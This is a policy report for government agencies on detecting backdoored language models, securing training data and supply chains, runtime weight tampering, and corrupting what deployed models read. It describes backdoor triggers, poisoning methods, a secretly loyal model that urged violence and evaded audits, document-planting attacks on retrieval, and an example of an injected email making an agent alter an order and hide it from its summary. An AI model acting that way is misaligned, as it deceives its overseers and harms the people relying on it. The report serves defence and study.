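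Finally, it tests the ten candidates. To detect fixed responses, it tests each candidate on 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers suspiciously similar. To detect vulnerable code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using adapted versions of the two Sleeper Agents tasks. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote vulnerable code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five failures on fixed responses, the scanner selected part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on its list of candidates.

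Backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so recovering a fragment can be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger brought out the harmful responses. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

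These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the training examples in the fixed-response task were poisoned, which makes a model likely to memorise them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning only a tiny share of the training data, and nobody has shown that the scanner works on a backdoor planted that way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a discouraging check of the memorisation step. The backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. The check used simpler sampling than the full scanner, so it suggests that the scanner could miss such a backdoor but doesn't prove it.

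The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim also needs qualifying. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different constants for the two tasks, and the last step needs a measure suited to the behaviour, such as a program that finds vulnerabilities in code. Counting security flaws would not reveal a planted bias about Taiwan. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and acknowledges that it works best on fixed responses.

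### Searching for a known behaviour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Their accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, explains that every model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, the prompt "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and the mechanism is much like a backdoor. Without some idea of what counts as malicious, a search would turn up too many of these harmless behaviours to be useful.

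The defender has the weights but no training data and no clean copy of the model. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, turning negative in tone, and speaking ill of one named person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to any mention of that person.

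The crudest search was the most successful. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some misses were unavoidable because several backdoors barely worked. But the team had put the trigger on the list and tried each token in the position where the attacker had used it, so the test shows that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. A full scan of the vocabulary would include any single-token trigger, but the method soon becomes impractical for phrases, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token combinations.

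Three searches that used the model's gradients to construct a suitable input never recovered the trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks, strings that get around a model's safety limits whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. To tell jailbreaks from triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the input is tied to the weights that carry out, say, a refusal. If B is the strength of the internal refusal signal, θ the weights and x the input, they compute

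M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

and take σ₁, the largest factor by which M can stretch an input change. They then compare σ₁ with and without the candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c)/σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal weights, so ρ drops, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so ρ may separate triggers from jailbreaks less cleanly on new models. In the accompanying post, an earlier version of this measure recovered 42 per cent of triggers.

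The search's main weakness is false alarms. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens flipped the label, so it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first. In another, the trigger ranked 345th, behind many jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues reasonably reply that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points, but they measured this against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which the defender they assume doesn't have. They don't report how often the search would wrongly flag a clean model.

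### Testing through an interface

An agency that can reach a model only through an interface cannot read activations, analyse weights or compute ρ. Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on such models. The token search is an exception because it needs only prompts and answers. But it would take about 3.6 million answers per behaviour, and a supplier might well block a customer who sent that many requests for harmful content.

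Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can find hidden behaviour using prompts alone. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The models showed the hidden behaviour in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it and almost never in others, even those about a similar politician.

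The researchers then tested auditing techniques with different amounts of inside knowledge. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, started incriminating answers for them to finish, and had them write both sides of a conversation. When the auditor did not know which politician was involved, none of these techniques worked in any of 3,150 answers from the seven trained models, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the techniques worked at most 17 per cent of the time. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones either. Given both the name and the triggering condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced similar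 answers in 70 per cent, so even a well-informed audit could have flagged the wrong model.

Lamerton and Roger did not try any method that uses the weights, so their study doesn't show whether such methods would have succeeded. They cite an earlier blind exercise in which auditors who could look inside a model recovered its hidden objective, while direct questioning failed completely.

Checking the training data did better in their own study. A second model rated 100 random training conversations for suspicious content. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned. When 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations was. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but these samples are very small, and 3 per cent is nearly 20,000 times the poisoned share that Souly and colleagues needed.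 An agency renting a model will also rarely see its training data.

An agency that finds nothing in prompt testing therefore learns little more than that its testers did not hit on the right condition. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could make finding it even less likely by requiring two triggers at once, such as American code and the name of a particular company, which would not normally occur together in a developer's tests. For better assurance, the agency has to negotiate with the supplier, which could run agreed scans and hand over the results, or let government examiners work with the weights on its premises. Without such terms, an agency can inspect a model it downloads from a public website more thoroughly than one it pays a trusted American company for.

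### What an alarm is worth

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a test catches 95 per cent of tampered models but also flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that are really tampered with is

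95/(95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 per cent.

The false alarm rate makes an enormous difference, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| False alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Tampered models flagged | Share of flagged models tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 95 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Nobody knows how common tampering is, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The false alarm rates of the existing tools are almost as uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but the sample is so small that the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Testing several hundred clean models would cost little and resolve more uncertainty than refining the scanner again.

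A flag is still useful as a reason to look closer. In the example, it raises the probability of tampering 19-fold, and a second flag from an independent test with the same accuracy would raise it to about 27 per cent. Two scanners that rely on the same signal would not be independent, however. Trigger reconstruction has an advantage because it yields a string that an examiner can try. If adding an odd phrase to a request for code reliably produces security holes, the examiner no longer has to rely on probabilities, but still does not know who introduced the behaviour.

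Repairing a model is harder than confirming that it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, since weaknesses may remain after any repair. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control what the model did next. Hughes and colleagues removed half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. This roughly halved the success of backdoors against refusal, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Deleting 90 per cent of the weights strengthened a backdoor that made the tone negative. An agency that finds a backdoor should usually replace the model rather than try to repair it.

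### Are secret loyalties the gravest threat?

All these methods look for a condition that changes the model's behaviour. A secret loyalty, which Banerjee and Aarne rank as the most serious long-term threat, may have no such condition. Someone who plants a backdoor must also predict when it will be useful, whereas a secretly loyal model would identify opportunities to act by itself. Because many agencies and companies use the same few models, one successful attack could affect all of them.

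This argument holds only if an attacker can instil a hidden aim in a model, and the model can distinguish testing from real use, plan over long tasks and keep that aim through later training.

Banerjee and Aarne's view that models are not yet capable enough already looks dated. Hughes and colleagues describe a "rapid increase" in models' situational awareness and criticise research on poisoning for ignoring it. The NSA and its partners have already issued guidance on agents that act outside the user's intent, so a lack of agency is no longer much reassurance. Lamerton and Roger's experiment also shows that a narrow loyalty requires none of these abilities. Their small models did not scheme, but had learned from examples when to act and when to hold back, which was enough to defeat the auditors. No one has yet demonstrated a broader loyalty, in which a model pursues a hidden principal's interests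 across unfamiliar situations without having learned from examples when to act.

The same experiment supports Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that an outsider could produce such a loyalty with poisoned web text alone. A simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to work 70 per cent of the time. The loyalty also weakened in conversations unlike those used to train it.

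A broad loyalty would also be harder to hide in one respect. A model that keeps favouring one party leaves many traces, and investigators need to recognise only one of them, while a backdoor that fires once a year leaves a single trace. Banerjee and Aarne's own opening scenario, in which Chinese intelligence compromises software across the American economy in 2028, relies on a backdoored coding model, not a secret loyalty. A government deciding what to look for this year should put backdoors in coding models ahead of secret loyalties, even if secret loyalties could do the most harm.

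An agency cannot rely on inspection alone against either threat. Banerjee and Aarne recommend adding AI control, which means detecting and blocking a model's harmful actions while it works, because nobody may ever be certain about the model itself. For a coding model, that could mean having people or a separately developed model review its changes to sensitive programs, and denying it the permissions to install those changes itself.

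## Official guidance on securing AI data and supply chains

Nobody can reliably certify that a finished model is free of tampering, so a government depends heavily on keeping tampered material out of the model and on proving that the model in use is the one that testers examined. The NSA and allied agencies have issued two non-binding joint guidance sheets on how to do this, one on data and one on supply chains.

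### The 2025 sheet on data

NSA published *AI Data Security* (2025) with partners including CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three risks: data from an outside supplier may arrive inaccurate or already poisoned, someone may maliciously modify data, and the data a model receives in use may come to differ from the data it learned from. This last risk, called drift, can happen without an attacker.

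The agencies map these risks to the six stages of an AI system's life that NIST defines: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it. Supply chain risk is present at every stage. Malicious modification becomes possible when data collection starts, and drift becomes possible when the system goes into use. The agencies also want operators to reverify a model whenever it receives new data or user feedback, which would cover misleading "thumbs up" ratings that an outsider could submit.

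They make ten recommendations without sorting them by purpose. Sorted that way, only three are mainly about integrity:

| Recommendation | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Integrity |
| Verify data in storage and in transit | Integrity |
| Sign data and every revision digitally | Integrity |
| Process data on trusted infrastructure | Integrity and confidentiality |
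| Classify data and control access | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Encrypt data | Confidentiality |
| Use certified storage devices | Confidentiality |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Confidentiality |
| Delete data securely | Confidentiality |
| Reassess risks regularly | Both, indirectly |

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist deliberate forgery. A public formula, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, in this case 256 bits. Changing one letter in a file containing a billion documents changes about half of those bits. An attacker can construct a different file that matches an ordinary checksum, but the best known way to match a good 256-bit hash is to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, which is impossible in practice.

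But an attacker who can replace a file can often replace its recorded hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer holds a private key, which stays secret, and publishes a matching public key. For a dataset D with hash H(D), the signer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(D)),

and anyone can use the public key to check that s matches H(D). If someone changes the file, its hash changes and the old signature fails. The attacker can't produce a new signature without the private key. The NSA and its partners want each person who revises a dataset to sign the revision, using methods that a future quantum computer could not break. The weak point is the key, because a dishonest insider who has one can sign anything.

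A provenance record adds the data's history. It states where and when the collector obtained each item, the item's hash, and every later change, such as cropping an image, with the signature of whoever made it. The agencies recommend keeping this history in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Such ledgers usually include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

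hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Rewriting an old entry would change every hash after it. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

None of these methods tests whether the content is harmless, so a poisoned web page that the developer hashes, signs and correctly records will pass every later check. If investigators later learn that an adversary planted text on a particular site, the provenance record still helps by showing which datasets and models used it.

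The agencies also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate from suppliers of datasets and models. The certificate would attest only that the data is free of *known* compromised material, so a developer could honestly sign one for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The agencies admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

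### Expired domains and timed edits

The two attacks on web-scale datasets described in the sheet come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). The paper examines how an attacker could get material into a training set, which most earlier research had assumed was possible.

The first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits the way publishers distribute large image datasets. To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, a publisher often releases only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can then buy them and put different images at the same addresses, so users download different images from the ones the publisher saw.

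Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled 0.6 per cent of one older set. New datasets were vulnerable too, because domains can expire during the months it takes to collect one. On the day COYO-700M appeared, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

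They tested whether this would be enough by training an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60 per cent of the time. A second version of the attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture obscene more than 90 per cent of the time. The attack needed images with suitable captions, and the team allowed $1,000 for buying the domains that hosted them. The agencies quote both prices, but the $1,000 figure is better evidence of what an effective attack would have cost, since the $60 would have bought whichever images were cheapest.

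The team also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

To prevent this attack, the publisher can record a hash of every image, and users can discard any image that no longer matches. This works, but it also discards harmless images, because websites constantly resize and re-encode their pictures. About nine months after LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its roughly 408 million images had changed noticeably. A strict hash check would therefore have discarded at least 45 per cent of the dataset, although nobody had been seen using the attack.

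The other attack, frontrunning, works on text. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes complete snapshots for them instead. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits within minutes, so a randomly timed edit would rarely appear in a snapshot. But the software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within minutes, when it would copy each article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page right afterwards.

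The NSA and its partners repeat the estimate that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. That would take hundreds of thousands of edits in about a day, and volunteers would be likely to notice. A few hundred edits are more plausible, and in the experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. The agencies suggest copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Neither measure stops a subtle edit that looks correct to a reviewer.

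The open web, where developers get most of their text, is harder to protect because it has no trusted editors and no original version to hash. The agencies advise developers to trust a claim or caption only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This would hinder a lone attacker more than a state that can run hundreds of websites.

The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Five months later, the 250-document experiments showed that this does almost nothing against simple backdoors, though it may still help against sabotage.

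### Telling drift from an attack

A model suffers from drift if, for example, it underrates a rival's newest missiles because they appeared after its training. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that a slow decline in performance is probably drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change probably means that someone is trying to compromise the model.

The rule can mistake drift for an attack, and it can also miss real attacks. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would cause an abrupt change. A patient attacker can introduce false data slowly, so that the change looks like drift. A backdoor planted during training causes no change because it is already in the model when the model enters use. The rule may help operators decide what to investigate first, but they shouldn't use it to exclude the possibility of an attack.

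The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but this gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned data. Anyone who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the data checks each time.

### The supply chain sheet of March 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the second sheet on 16 October 2025, without foreign partners. Agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, then helped revise it. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reported the new version on 5 March 2026. The web page for the New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), is dated 6 March, and the NSA lists its copy under 13 March. The joint version therefore dates from early March 2026, although the New Zealand document still has a 2025 copyright notice.

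The sheet divides the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For each, the agencies list questions that buyers should ask suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, identifies the main additions as quarantining and testing data, testing a model's performance, and revising risk management to account for AI.

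Quarantine means keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have found no malware or obviously poisoned data. The agencies also ask buyers to obtain an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model, including the sources of its training data. Buyers should keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. If a supplier replaces a model with a newer version, buyers should test that version before anyone relies on it.

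The sheet also covers file formats that can store program code along with a model's weights. The code runs when someone loads the file, so an attacker can upload such a file to a sharing site and infect the computer of anyone who opens it. Using formats that hold only weights prevents this with almost no extra effort, so it is probably the easiest advice in either sheet to follow.

The agencies are too optimistic about two defences. The first is training several models and comparing their answers. This helps only if the models learned from different data, because models trained on the same poisoned web text may make the same mistake. The second is pruning, which means deleting some of a model's weights to disrupt anything an attacker has hidden in them. But in the backdoor-search experiments by Hughes and colleagues, deleting 90 per cent of the weights made one backdoor stronger.

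They also overstate the earlier joint guidance, writing that it "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". That 2025 sheet calls web-scale poisoning a viable threat but names no attacker or victim, and the research it relies on found no sign of real attacks.

### Changing a model after it has passed every check

The supply chain sheet covers hardware only briefly. The agencies advise treating it like any other technology, with signed drivers and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and a start-up process that verifies both. A demonstration in October 2026 showed what can happen if those protections fail.

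Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the security firm's work with the AI chipmaker Nvidia, in which researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was running. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second demonstration, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

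This bypasses the usual checks because a server verifies the weights file before copying the weights into memory. A component with enough privileges can then change the copy, while the file on disk still matches its signature. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the researchers call this an "integrity gap".

Other claims in the report are arguments rather than results. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a warning that a subtle change could lead a model to choose unsafe software components or write a particular kind of insecure code. This is plausible but harder than shifting one forecast, because the code must still work and the flaw must escape review. The researchers also argue that the problem extends beyond Nvidia's products and that states could exploit it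 against selected targets. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of equipment, so it benefits from alarm about such flaws, although two outside hardware specialists endorsed the findings and the firm briefed the NSA and CISA.

The attacker must already control a privileged part of the machine. Nvidia replied that the industry knows of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Other research suggests that gaining this privileged control is realistic. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the small processors that let administrators manage servers remotely, and built nine working exploits. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two teams took over a host computer by causing errors in the memory of its Nvidia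 graphics card. Their attacks work only when a protection called IOMMU is off, as it is by default.

An attacker needs less control to do crude damage. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack that repeatedly accesses one part of a graphics card's memory until electrical interference flips a bit in another. Part of each stored model weight is an exponent that sets its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a small weight by 65,536. One flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent, according to Red Hot Cyber. A performance test would reveal such sabotage, but could easily miss a change as narrow as the one to the Taiwan forecast.

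Signed checkpoints, which are saved weights with the developer's signature, protect against someone replacing the file on disk, because the server refuses to load a file whose signature is invalid. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the server should also check the registry of approved versions. To catch changes made after loading, the operator has to keep checking the model while it runs.

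One method is to periodically read the weights back from memory, hash them and compare the result with the signed hash. But a compromised machine might return the expected hash, so the check should run on separate hardware that the attacker doesn't control. If the check finds a change, reloading the clean file restores the model, but compromised firmware could alter it again.

Another method is to send the running model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Comparing the probabilities of each possible next word is more sensitive than comparing the finished text, because a small change in the weights may shift the probabilities without changing the chosen word. The test needs some tolerance because different chips produce slightly different probabilities. A narrow change might go unnoticed on unrelated questions, so an agency worried about tampering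 with forecasts on Taiwan should include questions about Taiwan and keep them secret. If the agency rents the model, this may be the only check it can run itself, and it still needs the supplier to provide the trusted copy or that copy's answers.

Commercial tools for such checks are at an early stage. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe software from their company, Stealthium, that links activity on a graphics chip to the program responsible. They used it in their own laboratory to detect a malicious program rewriting a model's weights, but describe the part that detects the weight changes themselves as ongoing research. A proposed open standard would allow weights to run only on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

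### Matching the protection to the data

Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues against a "one size fits all" approach to securing AI data. Policymakers focused on training data around 2017 and now focus on model weights, and each time they risk neglecting other kinds of AI data. He suggests choosing protections based on whether the data is in storage, in transit or in use, who might attack it, and who supplied it.

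The attacks in the two sheets and the Eclypsium report support Sherman's argument, because the check that catches one can be useless against another:

| Where someone interferes | What can reveal it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, before the developer collects it | Content filters, tests of the finished model | Hashes and signatures |
| Images at addresses on a dataset's list | A hash of each original image | A signature on the list alone |
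| A stored dataset or weights file | A hash or signature made before the change | Encryption alone |
| Weights in a running server's memory | Repeated checks of the running model | A signature check when the model loads |

The Eclypsium demonstration also shows why it matters whether data is in storage, in transit or in use. Encryption and signatures can protect weights well in the first two states, but someone who controls the machine can reach the weights while the model is using them.

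### Who follows the advice

When the NSA (2025) released the data sheet on 22 May 2025, it "encouraged" organisations to adopt the practices. The supply chain sheet lets each organisation decide which measures to put first. NIST's AI risk framework, which both sheets refer to, is also voluntary, as TechInformed points out. A critic could fairly object that busy agencies and companies will ignore expensive advice that nobody enforces.

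Cost is an objection to only some of the advice. Hashing and signing files and using safer file formats are cheap, but tracing the origin of trillions of words or training several models to compare them is expensive. The 2025 sheet advises organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. Almost every current language model learned from such data, so an agency that follows this advice must either rely on its supplier's checks or do without these models.

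There seems to be no public count of the organisations that follow either sheet, but there is some evidence about particular practices. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and report that six adopted their recommended integrity checks. Yet their overview lists cryptographic hashes for only two of the ten, and nearly all the download tools for those two ignored the hashes. The LAION hashes covered each image's URL and caption but not the image itself, so they would not have stopped the attack. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

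Model-sharing platforms also have gaps in their safeguards. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* still lists compulsory signing by these platforms as a proposal. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite 2025 research in which malicious model files continued to pass a popular platform's security checks.

Federal agencies struggle to follow even binding rules, as the missing safeguard information in their AI inventories shows. They are unlikely to do better with voluntary guidance, which strengthens the case for mandatory baselines, at least for inexpensive measures.

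## Corrupting what a military or government model reads in use

A model whose training data and weights pass every check can still mislead its users, because its answers also depend on what it reads while in use. A targeting system reads drone video, a benefits assistant reads case files, and an office agent reads email. An adversary who can falsify this material can corrupt the model's answers without tampering with the model itself.

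### Data as a military target

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that using AI to analyze large amounts of data has made corrupting that data a plausible military strategy. Its examples show that armed forces already depend widely on such analysis. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems that guide decisions in areas ranging from logistics to cyber operations. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

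They also warn of potentially profound consequences for civilian uses of data. Maven's sources suggest why. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the system searches information from satellites, the military's own drones and sensors, data brokers and social media. The last two hold mostly civilian data, so anyone who falsified it to mislead Maven would also mislead the businesses and researchers who use it. The Iranian example creates the same problem in reverse, since a country whose enemy uses commercial models to find targets has a motive to falsify public information about its own bases.

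Traditional sabotage usually does visible harm soon after the act, as the Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* points out. Poisoning an armoured vehicle's petrol also affects few civilians, unlike poisoning a dataset that soldiers and civilians share. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* nevertheless favours covert American efforts to make rivals' AI less reliable, and expects rivals to try the same against American surveillance, targeting and logistics.

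An adversary can alter the records or sensor readings that a model receives, plant documents in the collection it searches, or hide instructions in text that an AI agent handles. A hypothetical assistant that manages supplies for a remote base can illustrate all three methods.

### Altered stock records

Suppose the base's generators use 10 fuel filters a day, and new filters take 14 days to arrive. The supply officers want a reserve of 60, so the assistant should recommend an order whenever the stock is below

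10 × 14 + 60 = 200.

The base has 160 filters. If the officers order today, the delivery will arrive when 20 are left. But an intruder has changed the figure in the stock database from 160 to 460. The assistant compares 460 with 200 and reports that no order is necessary. An officer reads this in the daily summary, sees nothing odd and gives the space on the next convoy to other cargo.

The database keeps subtracting the 10 filters issued each day, so the false figure falls as a true one would. The false figure will take 26 days to reach 200, but the shelf will be empty after 16. Even if the officers place an order that same day, the base will have no filters for two weeks.

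The assistant read the record and did the arithmetic correctly, and a spreadsheet would have produced the same recommendation. AI makes the attack more dangerous mainly by removing people who used to handle the figures, such as a storekeeper who prepared the order by hand and might have remembered that the shelf was half empty.

Sensor data can mislead in a similar way. A decoy vehicle produces a genuine image of a false target. Software turns the image into a record with a vehicle type and location, a model combines this record with others, and the commander receives the resulting assessment. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, notes that corrupted data, unlike propaganda, can affect people who never see the original manipulation.

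Connecting more systems creates more ways for false data to enter. The Pentagon is building a network, CJADC2, to link sensors and personnel across all the armed services. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch warns that CJADC2's models will also need data from less secure networks. Finch, whose employer sells security technology for such connections, wants the network to treat all incoming data as untrusted until it is verified. That is sensible, but a record can come from the right depot, contain no malware, and still misstate how many filters the depot has.

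### Planted documents

Many assistants search a store of documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. A planted document therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and then cause the model to base its answer on it rather than on the genuine passages.

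At the imaginary base, an attacker could leave the stock records alone and instead upload a notice to a shared folder stating that the base no longer needs a reserve and that earlier instructions are obsolete. The ordering threshold would drop from 200 filters to 140. With 160 on the shelf, the assistant would again recommend no order.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how often a single planted document succeeds. Four systems, all built on OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini model, answered 921 factual questions using a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, the search normally found a passage with the right answer. Korn planted either an ordinary false passage or one designed to deceive. The deceptive passage began with the question itself, so that the search would find it, and claimed that many outdated sources gave the wrong answer.

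| System | Passages read | Success of ordinary false passage | Success of designed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 10 | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 10 per search | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten models that debate, one passage each | 10 | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Model that sorts through whole articles | about 2,600 | 16.1% | 24.4% |

These figures cover only questions that the system had answered correctly without the planted passage and for which it then retrieved that passage. Systems that read 10 passages retrieved the ordinary passage only about 61.5 per cent of the time, but retrieved the designed passage almost every time.

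The same model was more than three times as easy to fool in one system as in another. Korn can't say whether the last system did best because it read more genuine evidence or because it compared the evidence better. The debating system had a drawback, since it gave no definite answer to 41.4 per cent of the questions even when nobody had planted anything. Users would also seldom have received a warning, since at most 21.6 per cent of answers to the designed attack were correct and pointed out the contradiction. A comparison with human ratings suggests that the true figure was about half that.

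Government agencies should worry in particular about documents that claim older sources are out of date. An agency's new directives often replace old ones, so it can't tell a model to distrust every document that makes this claim.

Defences can look much more effective than they are. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes three layers of protection that cut an attack's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent on 100 questions. When the attacker stopped putting the question at the top of each document and gave the documents plausible titles, all 500 documents tested got past the first layer. The attack then succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent without any defence. *RAGSentinel* (2026) offers the explanation that text-only filters rely on the one thing the attacker fully controls.

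The *TriShieldRAG* experiments also included a panel of checkers, which agreed most strongly where the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Checkers that read the same planted evidence can all make the same mistake, as can models trained on the same poisoned text.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material that an AI agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to agents combining trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. The model has no firm boundary between the two.

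Suppose the supply assistant can now update orders itself, and the officers have ordered more filters. An attacker emails a delivery note for another item and adds a line telling the assistant to mark the filter order as delivered and leave the change out of its summary. An officer asks the assistant to process the day's delivery notes. The assistant opens the email, treats the added line as part of its instructions, changes the order and writes a summary that looks normal.

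In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, while new attacks developed for this model with the UK's AI Security Institute worked 81 per cent. The model is long out of date, but the test still shows that a good score against old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

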